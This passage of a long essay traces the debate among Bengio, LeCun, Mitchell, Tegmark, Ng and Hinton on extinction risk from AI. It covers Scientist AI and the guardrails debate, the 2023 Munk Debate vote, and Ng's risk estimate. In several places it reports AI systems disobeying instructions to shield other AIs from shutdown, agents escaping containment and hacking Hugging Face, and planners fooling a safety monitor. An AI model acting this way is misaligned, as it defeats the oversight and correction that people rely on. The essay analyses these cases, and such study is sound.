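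Bengio explained the method to 80,000 Hours in 2026. Current LLMs learn to predict what a person would write, and then learn from rewards to write what people approve of. Scientist AI would learn to estimate what is true. Its developers would label most of its training text as something somebody said, and a much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. If the text included "the Earth is flat", the system would learn only that somebody had written it. It would then look for the explanation that best fits all the evidence, which is probably that some people hold a false belief. Users could ask it how likely any statement is to be true.

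At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, since goals could give them dangerous drives. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply, a post in which he rejected "the whole premise" and said he did not think any system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". He recommended instead that AI systems have goals, and that engineers build them so that they can do nothing except fulfill those goals within safety guardrails.

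Part of this disagreement is about the word "objective". Scientist AI's training objective is to explain its data as well as possible. When people use it, it would have no preference about the state of the world, just as a weather model has no preference about whether it rains. Weather forecasts are still useful, so LeCun's claim is too strong if by "objective" he means such a preference. His claim is more convincing for a machine that has to act, such as a household robot.

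LeCun's description of LLMs is also incomplete, because it fits only the first stage of their training, in which they imitate human writing. Developers then train them by trial and error to complete tasks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio argued that after this second stage a system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. On that account, LLMs do have goals, even though nobody explicitly specified them.

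Bengio's and LeCun's views are closer on the dangers of imitation. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He said it was hard to see how this helps a system reach its own goal, but that it was a very human thing to do. If he is right, imitating humans can give a machine something like a survival instinct even though the machine never evolved. This possibility does not appear in the 2019 article. LeCun can accept it without much difficulty, since he wants to replace LLMs anyway.

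### How the two designs compare

Two weeks before the summit, both men had presented their designs at a workshop at Mila. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), Bengio proposed a way to measure whether a predictor is secretly pursuing some goal:

*G* = P(goal achieved | people use the predictor) − P(goal achieved | no prediction).

A predictor with a high *G* is steering events toward that goal. Bengio argued that this is very unlikely to happen by chance, because reaching a goal takes many correct steps. If each of 100 moves in the board game Go had a 1 percent chance of being right by luck, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.01^100, or 10^−200. This calculation covers random errors but not a training process that consistently pushes the system toward a goal. When someone in the audience asked about that, Bengio answered that the system's training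 would depend only on data already observed and never on the effects of its own predictions, which rules out training it by trial and error in the world.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that only observes correlations can't learn what causes what, however much data it has, unless it takes actions or starts with causal assumptions. This is a real difficulty for a system that relies on raw observations. It may matter less for one that reads scientific papers, since many report experiments in which people took actions.

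Bengio also has an answer to LeCun's criticism that a system without goals can't be useful, but it brings him much closer to LeCun's position. He admitted to 80,000 Hours that he could have explained his idea better, and that companies want agents with goals. In the short term, he would use Scientist AI to check other AI agents' actions and block the dangerous ones. After that, he wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

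LeCun's objective-driven AI would also predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them within limits. A rough formula for either design is to choose the action *a* that

maximizes P(goal | *a*), subject to P(harm | *a*) < *ε*,

where *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of harm. The coffee robot would leave the kitchen door unlocked under this rule, provided that it recognized locking the door as harmful.

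LeCun and Bengio would ensure this in different ways. LeCun told the workshop that his guardrails would constrain the system while it plans, so that no prompt could bypass them, and he called this "safe by construction". But the guardrails cover only the harms that their designers describe and the system predicts. Bengio would ask the predictor in ordinary language whether an action is harmful. Designers then don't have to list every harmful action, but the system's safety depends on the predictor's answers.

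Bengio acknowledged that a planner much cleverer than the predictor could find actions that the predictor wrongly approves. He had raised the same problem about discriminators in 2019. He proposed that the predictor report its confidence in each answer, so that the system can reject an action when confidence is low. That helps only if the reported confidence is low when the predictor is likely to be wrong.

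### What each man changed

In 2019 Bengio presented the instrumental convergence argument as Russell's, but by September 2026 he was making it himself in his essay on why AI agents lie and cheat. He had also answered the question he asked the others in 2019, telling 80,000 Hours that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more hopeful about a technical solution.

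Bengio's technical views changed much less than his sense of urgency. In 2019 he already liked Russell's idea that an AI should be uncertain about the effects of its actions and avoid those that might hurt people. He now wants Scientist AI to do something similar. He was also worried in 2019 that people would use powerful AI to seize power.

By 2026 LeCun had dropped one of his 2019 objections, that the whole debate was pointless without the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines. He had repeated it in 2023, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, but by 2026 he had a design to recommend. He also made a stronger claim for its safety. In 2019 he expected mistakes and trusted engineers to correct them, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, whereas in 2026 he wrote that a system must obey its guardrails by construction.

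LeCun remained confident that competent designers would prevent disaster. When Forlini asked him about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, he said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "horribly designed" containment. He called such incidents "totally preventable", in keeping with his view that safety is an engineering problem. But Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its designers asked. In 2019 LeCun had compared Russell's worry to fearing that cars would be built without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to do that. By his own account of the containment, OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, later did something close to it.

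## The 2023 Munk Debate and its audience vote

On June 22, 2023, in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat," and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted at the start and again at the end. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a series that a Canadian charity has run since 2008, and it sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Mitchell had debated Russell on a nearly identical resolution on the series' podcast in February 2021, again arguing against it, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI noted in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

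Each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, then led about 40 minutes of open discussion, which was followed by closing statements. The side that gains votes during the debate wins, so a side can win while most of the audience still disagrees with it.

### The four cases

Tegmark began with the growing destructive power of technology, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording. He argued that engineers can make weaker technologies safe by trial and error, but that superhuman AI would be too powerful for that. In an interview with The Hub before the debate, he described three routes to extinction. First, an AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, much as people unintentionally drive species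 extinct when they cut down rainforest for money. Second, someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might have an obedient AI. Third, companies, armies and governments that leave decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until humans are no longer in control or needed.

The competition route involves no malicious intent or disobedient machine, so LeCun's guardrails would not prevent it. The skeptics answered on stage that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. The proponents replied that earlier machines left some work that people could do better, but superhuman AI would leave none.

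LeCun presented safety as an engineering problem. He told The Hub that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. Engineers would build a system about as clever as a mouse, test it in isolation, and only then build a cleverer one. If they could not make the technology safe, "we're just not going to build it". As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which governments and engineers abandoned as too dangerous. The precedent is weak because nobody had much to lose by giving up nuclear cars, whereas governments that feared their rivals built thousands of nuclear weapons in the same decade.

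As for misuse, LeCun expected well-meaning people to have more money and more powerful AI than criminals, and pointed out that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. On stage he also proposed building emotions such as empathy into AI, and developing it openly so that millions of people could check it, as they do with Wikipedia.

Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine and that nothing in science rules out building other machines as capable. He thought this might take a few years or a few decades. Digital machines would also have the advantage of sharing whatever they learn. Once such systems were easy to obtain, he told The Hub, somebody would almost certainly misuse them, through malice or misunderstanding. He would have worried even if they were 20 years away, because societies take decades to respond to a danger, as they did with climate change.

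Mitchell considered three scenarios. She dismissed a malevolent superintelligence as unrealistic for the foreseeable future and repeated her 2019 argument against a superintelligence that misreads its instructions. She told Griffiths that only the third, people using AI to destroy humanity, was plausible. But she argued that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online, and that to succeed they would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She said complex societies are fragile but also resilient. This is a good argument about sudden shocks, such as a single attack. It is less reassuring about an opponent that studies each layer and adapts to it, although Mitchell did not think AI would become one.

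### How LeCun and Mitchell disagreed

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the resolution for conflicting reasons. Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023), a post-mortem published five days later, describes LeCun as believing that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, through research such as his own rather than through LLMs. It describes Mitchell as believing that LLMs are a dead end, that LeCun's program will also fail, and that AI capable of threatening humanity will not arrive in the foreseeable future. Before the debate, Bengio had named LeCun among the experts who thought machines smarter than people might be only a few years away. LeCun later put human-level AI 5 to 10 years away, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

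LeCun's research will not reach its goal if Mitchell is right. If LeCun is right instead, Mitchell's main reason for not worrying will no longer hold within a couple of decades, and safety will depend entirely on LeCun's guardrails.

A listener could still find the pair more reassuring than either speaker alone. Suppose that the listener gives Mitchell a 60 percent chance of being right that no such AI is coming, and gives LeCun a 60 percent chance of being right about control if she is wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then

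0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

which is lower than the 40 percent that would remain if only one of them had spoken. It is still well above the 10 percent that Tegmark considered enough to worry about. LeCun compared the risk with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. To get from these two arguments to that figure, the listener would have to leave each of them only about a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

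### The count

The audience first voted 67 percent for the resolution and 33 percent against. Karl von Wendt reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that 92 percent said the debate might change their minds, which Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, saw no clear majority, called the debate a draw for the time being, and promised ticket holders a ballot by email within 24 hours. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage and got almost a tie. After Griffiths had announced the problem, a figure of 61 to 39 appeared on the screen without explanation. It circulated as the result for a few days, although it may have come from a handful of votes or from the malfunction.

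The final vote was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a 4-point gain the following week. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 is 3.8 points.

The organizers did not publish the number of email ballots, and the result means little without it. If 500 people replied, and they were a random sample of the audience, the standard error of the final percentage would be

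√(0.64 × 0.36 / 500) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 68 percent, which includes the opening figure of 67. With 200 replies the standard error would be 3.4 points, larger than the whole swing.

But people who answer an email the next day are not a random sample. Suppose that nobody changed their mind, and that 30 percent of the resolution's supporters returned a ballot, compared with 34 percent of its opponents. Supporters would then make up

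(0.67 × 0.30) / (0.67 × 0.30 + 0.33 × 0.34) ≈ 64 percent

of the replies, which reproduces the official result exactly. The bias could also have run the other way and hidden a larger loss for the proponents, as the show of hands hints.

Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show that, because a swing measures only the net change. If 500 people had voted both times, with 40 switching to the skeptics and 25 to the proponents, the swing would have been 3 points, although 13 percent had switched sides.

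The swing was small for the series. In the 32 other Munk Debates with a recorded swing, from 2008 to November 2026, the median was 6 points and the range was 0 to 28. Twelve of them had smaller swings than the AI debate. The series had also had voting trouble before, and the organizers had to correct the published results of debates in 2018 and 2019.

Even a perfect count would have been hard to interpret. The speakers didn't agree on what a yes vote meant, so two people with the same view of the danger could have voted on opposite sides. According to *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), Tegmark told the audience "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. LeCun's asteroid comparison implies a risk above zero, so on Tegmark's reading LeCun should have voted for the resolution.

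### Talking past each other

Byrnes favors the resolution, but most of his complaints apply to both teams. He found five ways in which they talked past each other.

1. They disagreed about whether to count the work that would prevent a disaster. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an observer may think the danger small, while the fire chief thinks about it constantly because prevention is the chief's job. LeCun saw no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem. Bengio replied that if LeCun was proposing solutions, "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".
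2. They drifted into arguing about dates and about LLMs, although the resolution covered all AI research and set no deadline. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was most annoyed with Bengio, who nearly conceded on stage that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. Yet Bengio had told The Hub that people should start work whether it was three years away or 30.
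3. They used arguments that also worked by association. Byrnes did not single out an example, but Mitchell compared warnings about AI with baseless fears of vaccines, and Bengio compared AI companies with oil companies that hid the damage they did. Each comparison contains a real argument, and also places the other side in bad company.
4. They moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do. LeCun used part of his opening to defend open-source AI, and Tegmark wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, as drug makers must. Byrnes himself thought the risk very large and was nevertheless weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs.
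5. They moved from whether the risk exists to whether it deserves attention. Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Byrnes objected that this assumes the resolution is false, when that was the question.

Byrnes thought the first of these mattered least, but it may explain more of LeCun and Bengio's disagreement than he thought. Both wanted people to work on safety but disagreed mainly about how likely that work was to succeed. A vote on "existential threat" could not distinguish listeners who expected no danger from those who expected engineers to deal with it.

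Byrnes also suggested cruxes. LeCun's was whether his proposed design would produce an obedient machine, which Byrnes doubted on technical grounds. If LeCun gave up his belief in the design, he would also lose his answer to misuse, because good people cannot use safe, powerful AI to stop dangerous AI if nobody knows how to build the safe kind.

Byrnes listed four propositions he would try to defend to Mitchell. The first was that nobody should be 99 percent confident that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away. The second was that 30 years is still part of the foreseeable future, as it is for climate policy or pensions. The third was that a system can know what people consider wrong without caring, and the fourth was that a danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. To illustrate the last, he imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach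 the Earth. No one could calculate the odds of an attack from past data, he argued, but it would be absurd to call them negligible.

A skeptic can object that the astronomers have seen the fleet, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Bengio replied in part on stage, saying that there is no evidence of a teapot in space between Jupiter and Saturn but plenty of evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. That trend makes extremely capable AI more plausible, though it gives little indication of whether such AI would be hostile.

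The propositions about time seem more likely to be cruxes. Mitchell told The Hub that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, so she did not claim to know that dangerous AI would never come. She and Byrnes disagreed about how soon it might come and how far ahead people should plan.

### Why the proponents gained nothing

Von Wendt, who does public outreach on AI risk, expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He skipped to the end of the video, saw the 61 to 39 figure, and tried to explain what had gone wrong. He called himself heavily biased and his explanation highly speculative.

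He thought Mitchell's blunt dismissal of the risk had made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, since LeCun admitted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous. Mitchell's rules of thumb, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology, were familiar to everybody, while the proponents' arguments were new to most listeners and harder to follow. Bengio and Tegmark also held almost identical views, so neither could make the other look moderate. He suggested introducing orthogonality and instrumental convergence at the start, answering the rules of thumb directly, and pairing Bengio with somebody more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone.

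This might be good advice for debaters, but the six-point loss it is meant to explain probably never happened. Von Wendt also thought that neither Mitchell nor LeCun seemed very familiar with instrumental goals or the orthogonality thesis, but LeCun's 2019 exchange with Russell and Mitchell's 2021 paper show that they knew both well. They had considered these ideas and rejected them, which makes their minds harder to change.

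In the comments, Bengio corrected von Wendt, who had given 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio had been talking about the probability of superhuman AI. The figure came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The two probabilities can differ widely. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 30 percent chance, and thinks it would cause a catastrophe one time in ten, would put the risk at 3 percent.

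Several other listeners thought the skeptics had argued better. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, including that AI may reduce other existential risks and that intelligence does not go with a desire for power. The same commenter accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof and regretted that the organizers had invited him. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, the podcasters Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the debaters' claims largely speculative and complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. A reader of von Wendt's post on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that Tegmark had used a rule of thumb too, when he extrapolated from sticks and guns to AI.

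The commenter who preferred the skeptics' arguments still moved toward Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with. This suggests another explanation for the audience's vote, which is that the skeptics may have told the audience more that was new to it. By June 2023, newspapers had covered warnings about extinction for months and had given much less coverage to detailed rebuttals. Another reader thought that hearing two equally clever teams disagree pushes people toward 50-50 whatever the arguments are. Because 67 percent of the audience voted against the skeptics' position at the start, that effect alone would favor the skeptics.

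### The debaters and the audience

The audience members had bought tickets, and nearly all of them said they were willing to change their minds. The four debaters had spent years thinking about AI, and the interviews they gave beforehand are better evidence than the audience vote of what it would take to persuade them.

Griffiths asked each debater which of the other side's arguments deserved the most credence. Mitchell named misuse, then explained why she did not believe AI would make it an existential threat. LeCun named the problem of designing safe AI, and added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." Neither of the proponents, Tegmark and Bengio, named an argument of the skeptics that gave him pause. Tegmark said it was encouraging that so many researchers had signed the extinction statement, and Bengio talked about the value of regulation and of not giving up.

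Griffiths also asked LeCun what he would have to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun described Hinton's change of mind and repeated his own argument about dominance, but did not name any observation that would change his own mind. Debaters about to go on stage have little reason to name one, but without it the proponents could not know what evidence to bring.

The two skeptics held to their positions afterwards, Mitchell in the 2024 interview with El País and LeCun in the 2026 exchange with Bengio.

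A well-run audience vote can show which case appeals more to people hearing the arguments for the first time, on one evening, from particular speakers. To learn whether a debate persuades researchers, the organizers would need an audience of researchers. They would have to ask for probabilities and reasons, compare each person's answers before and after the debate, and ask again some months later. The Toronto organizers collected anonymous yes-or-no votes from the general public and lost track of some of them.

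## Andrew Ng's request for conversations about extinction risk

On June 5, 2023, seventeen days before the Munk Debate, Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that he didn't get how AI posed a risk of extinction, and asked who had a thoughtful view of it that he should hear. Two days later he repeated the request in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement the week before, and that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and he promised to report back.

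In 2015, Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. In 2023, before his request, he and LeCun recorded a conversation against the proposed pause in AI training, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. His June letter summarized four commentators who rejected the extinction warnings and none who defended them. One was the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng added some old examples, including a fear that elevators caused brain fever. But he noted that prominent scientists supported this wave of fear, and he wanted to make sure he understood the risk because he respected some of them.

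### Who should talk to him

On the day of the tweet, Lang (2023) posted *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and said somebody should find a way to connect with Ng. One commenter thought plenty of people could talk to him, but that it would be a mess if they all tried. The commenter assumed Russell would already have had the conversation if he were the right person, and thought the same might be true of Yudkowsky. The remaining candidates were Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; and Bengio, whom the commenter favored if technical standing mattered more than skill at explaining.

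The commenter also suggested explaining the risk to Ng through AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let GPT-4 pursue tasks on its own. Its users had asked it first to do office chores, then to help humanity, and then to destroy humanity. The commenter proposed discussing these requests in reverse order. An AI told to destroy humanity raises the questions of how powerful AI will become and how fast society can adapt. An AI told to help humanity could go wrong because human values are complicated. An AI told to fix some code could still be dangerous because of instrumental goals, but the commenter thought most people didn't need to hear that argument.

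That may be good advice for a general audience, but following it with Ng would have meant leaving out instrumental convergence, the step in the argument that Russell and LeCun had disputed in 2019.

### The talks with Hinton and Bengio

Hinton talked with Ng that same month. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they agreed that AI researchers need a consensus on the main threats, like the one climate scientists have reached on global warming. Hinton argued that when researchers disagree, other people can pick whichever expert suits their agenda. He and Ng also thought it important to settle whether chatbots understand what they say. Hinton thinks they do, because predicting the next word well takes complex interactions between learned features, not just a count of which words appear together. He expected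 a shared answer to bring researchers closer to agreement on the risks.

Agreeing on what AI models understand seems unlikely to settle Ng and Hinton's disagreement about risk, because they could still disagree about what a more capable model would do with that understanding. By December, Ng was writing that AI systems were smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, and he treated this as a reason not to worry. Hinton also thinks the systems understand a great deal, but he finds it alarming. They also left open how to test for understanding.

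The comparison with climate science is also imperfect, because climate scientists agreed about a temperature rise they had measured, and nobody has a comparable measurement for extinction. Ng himself wrote in December that assessing the risk required something better than "taking the average of people's opinions".

Ng's recorded exchange with Bengio took place on January 22, 2025, during a Davos panel on artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. Ng dismissed the concern that such AI would spiral out of control. He described it as a tool that would do immense good as it became cheaper and more widely available, and Bengio strongly disagreed, according to RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos*. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes an attempt to find common ground near the end, though clear differences remained. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists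 five panelists for the 45-minute session, so each had at most nine minutes, which is very little time to work through an argument with five or six steps.

### What Ng reported back

On October 25, 2023, Ng reported on these conversations, as he had promised, in the Halloween issue of The Batch (2023). The people he spoke to worried that someone could use AI to create a bioweapon, or that an AI system could inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and wrote that they came down to "it could happen". He added that he could not prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. In the same month, he also clashed publicly with Hinton over whether big companies were exaggerating the danger.

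Ng did not name the people or explain their arguments at length, so readers cannot tell whether the explanations were vague or only his summary of them was. His complaint of vagueness is fair to the comparison with other species, which is an analogy with no steps to examine, but less fair to the bioweapon worry, which at least involves a specific weapon and user. Ng did not mention the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off, either in this letter or in his later statement to the Senate. Perhaps nobody made it to him, or he did not think it worth reporting.

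On December 6 he attended the US Senate's forum on "doomsday scenarios". Bengio and Russell were there too, along with Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction (U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists the participants). In his *Written Statement*, Ng told the senators that he had spoken with many of the leading voices and still saw no "plausible path" to extinction. He then wrote out a path himself and put a number on each step:

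1. One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For example, someone asks it to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that killing everyone is the best way. Ng gave this less than 1 chance in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice the rogue system and raise the alarm or stop it. He gave this less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human, perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating the people who control them. He gave this less than 1 in 100 as well, because of the safeguards around such weapons.

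Multiplying the three gives

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and said that he meant it to show a method, although he did believe that the risk was "vanishingly small". Constantin repeated the number in 2026 without those qualifications.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each were ten times higher, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Ng also multiplied the second and third steps as if they were independent, but a system clever enough to get hold of nuclear weapons is probably also good at hiding. Suppose that one rogue system in 100 is far more capable than anything watching it and has a 50 percent chance of passing each of these steps, while the others have a 0.5 percent chance. Each step taken alone still has a probability of about 1 percent, as Ng assumed. But the chance of passing both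 is now about

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

which is 25 times the figure that Ng used. The total rises to about 1 in 400,000.

That is still tiny, so this error explains little of the gap between Ng and Carlsmith, who used the same method and arrived at more than 10 percent. Most of the gap exists because they were estimating different things. Ng's first step requires a system to adopt a goal that includes killing everyone. Carlsmith asked whether developers would deploy systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, which is much easier to imagine. Carlsmith also counted a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, whereas Ng counted only the death of every human.

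### Ng's test of GPT-4

The week after the forum, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng described an experiment that tested the first step. He gave GPT-4 a pretend control for starting a nuclear war. Then he asked it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. He varied the wording over many attempts, but GPT-4 never used the control and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

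Ng's experiment directly tests the climate story that Russell and Mitchell argued about in 2019. The result supports Mitchell's side, because GPT-4 evidently could infer that nobody wanted it to start a war. It does little to support a figure of 1 in 1,000. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so Ng would have needed about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, the figure would apply only to GPT-4 and to prompts like these. The experiment also cannot address the stronger version of the argument, in which a much more capable system can accurately predict what people want but pursues a different goal.

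Ng thought deliberate misuse deserved more study, and bioweapons most of all. Here he relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a faster part speeds up a whole task. If a tool speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the effort that remains is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

If AI can help with only 10 percent of the work (*f* = 10 percent), at least 90 percent of the effort remains however good the tool is. But if AI made 90 percent of the work ten times faster, only 19 percent of the effort would remain. The argument therefore depends on how much of the process AI can help with, and Ng had seen no evidence that it helped with more than a few steps.

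He also told the Senate that he expected drug companies to be using AI to create many new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could build such weapons with it, so those cures would serve as an early warning. He deserves credit for naming an observation in advance, which LeCun did not do when Griffiths asked him in Toronto. But the warning might come late, because new drugs, unlike weapons, need years of clinical trials.

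### From asking for reasons to explaining them away

A year after reporting back, Ng tried to explain why people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published in The Batch on October 30, 2024. The letter came a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Ng had opposed. He repeated his charge of regulatory capture and added that some entrepreneurs impress investors by hinting that their technology could destroy the world. He also said he had watched people make mild statements about the dangers, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist.

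That last mechanism is plausible, but it applies equally to people who reassure the public. Ng runs AI Fund, which invests in AI companies. In 2023 he wrote that talk of extinction was scaring high school students away from AI, and he disclosed that the students were taking courses designed by one of those companies. These interests don't refute his view, just as a speaker's fee doesn't refute Bengio's.

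In late March 2026 Ng wrote a long thread about what he called the "anti-AI coalition". According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), a blogger's summary, he wanted the technology community to learn to distinguish genuine concern from engineered attempts to control the narrative. Ng thus allowed, as he had in 2023, that some opponents are sincere. But sorting arguments by motive does not help anyone decide whether they are correct.

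Hinton and Ng met again in August 2026, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, on a panel with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. As new evidence, Hinton cited recent cases of AI systems escaping the isolated environments where companies test them, and a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers had built with LLMs. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Buntz (2026) quotes him as saying that an ordinary worm looks for the same flaw everywhere, while the Toronto worm finds new flaws and so "can keep spreading".

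Ng accepted that there were security risks, but said that models trained on the public internet naturally become good at many things, from school exams to cyberattacks. He objected to the story of AI as "a separate species that could take over the world". The escapes do not show an AI system choosing to wipe out humanity, so they leave the first step of his 2023 estimate unproven. They do weaken his reason for thinking it so unlikely. He had argued that models know they should obey the law and avoid doing harm, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer did not behave as though they knew this.

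Ng and Hinton also disagreed openly about timing. Ng said that people have decades of accumulated context that AI lacks, and that he saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people at everything within 20 years and "probably less" (The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*). They also disagreed about who had led Google Brain. In 2023 the two had hoped for a consensus, but Hinton now told the audience, "It should be clear by now that we don't all agree" (WAV Group's *AI Legends*, 2026).

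Six weeks later, after Coxon's resignation, Ng made his remark about science fiction to Bloomberg TV and said the industry was again stoking fear to get publicity and shape regulation. Constantin wrote that The Next Web's own reporting had found people imitating one another but no sign of coordination.

### Whether anyone gave him a path

In his Senate statement, Ng called for a list of the steps that lead to catastrophe, with a probability for each, and urged Congress to fund government agencies to do that work. Proponents had already supplied parts of this analysis. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio pointed readers to his own scenarios for how rogue AI might arise and to a paper that catalogued many others. But Bengio's scenarios were mainly descriptions, and Carlsmith assigned probabilities to general premises rather than to any particular way of killing people. Ng's statement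 does not discuss either of them.

The proponents at the Senate forum mostly argued in general terms. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) begins with the speed of progress, noting that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) explains why people should expect to lose control of very capable AI, and says that the methods of the last fifty years would not work on it. Ng compared AI with electric motors, which governments regulate only as parts of cars or medical devices. Someone who accepts that comparison has little reason to accept Bourgon's conclusion.

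Many proponents think Ng was asking for the wrong thing. An amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to say which moves will do it, and an amateur who could predict the moves would be a grandmaster too. On this view, the same goes for a contest with a superintelligence. There may also be a great many routes to disaster. If there were 1,000 independent routes, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, the chance that at least one of them happened would be

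1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 5 percent,

although a skeptic who examined any single route would rightly call it negligible.

Ng's method also makes it hard for any scenario to persuade him. He calls an argument vague if it lacks details, but each added detail lowers the scenario's probability because it is one more thing that has to come true. He had also warned the senators, quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that vivid images lead people to overestimate the odds of a disaster, so a gripping story about extinction would have made him more suspicious.

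The chess analogy was unlikely to persuade Ng. People trust the prediction that a grandmaster will beat an amateur because grandmasters have done so in countless games, and no such record exists for AI and humanity. The analogy also depends on there being a stronger opponent that is trying to win, which Ng doubts. Listing more routes to extinction does not address that doubt. Apart from deliberate misuse, they all begin with an AI system turning against people, so their combined probability cannot exceed that of this first event, which Ng put below 1 in 1,000. A proponent would have had a better chance of changing his mind by disputing that estimate, which he had based on how well the models of 2023 behaved, than by discussing how AI might kill people.

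## Disputes on social media, 2023 to 2025

Ng first made his request for conversations in a tweet, and between 2023 and 2025 he, LeCun and their opponents did much of their arguing on Twitter, renamed X in July 2023. These exchanges were shorter and angrier than the two long ones between LeCun and Bengio on Facebook. In April 2023 LeCun was arguing about what a superintelligence would do, but by October he and Ng were mostly arguing about why people warn about one.

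### LeCun and Yudkowsky, April 2023

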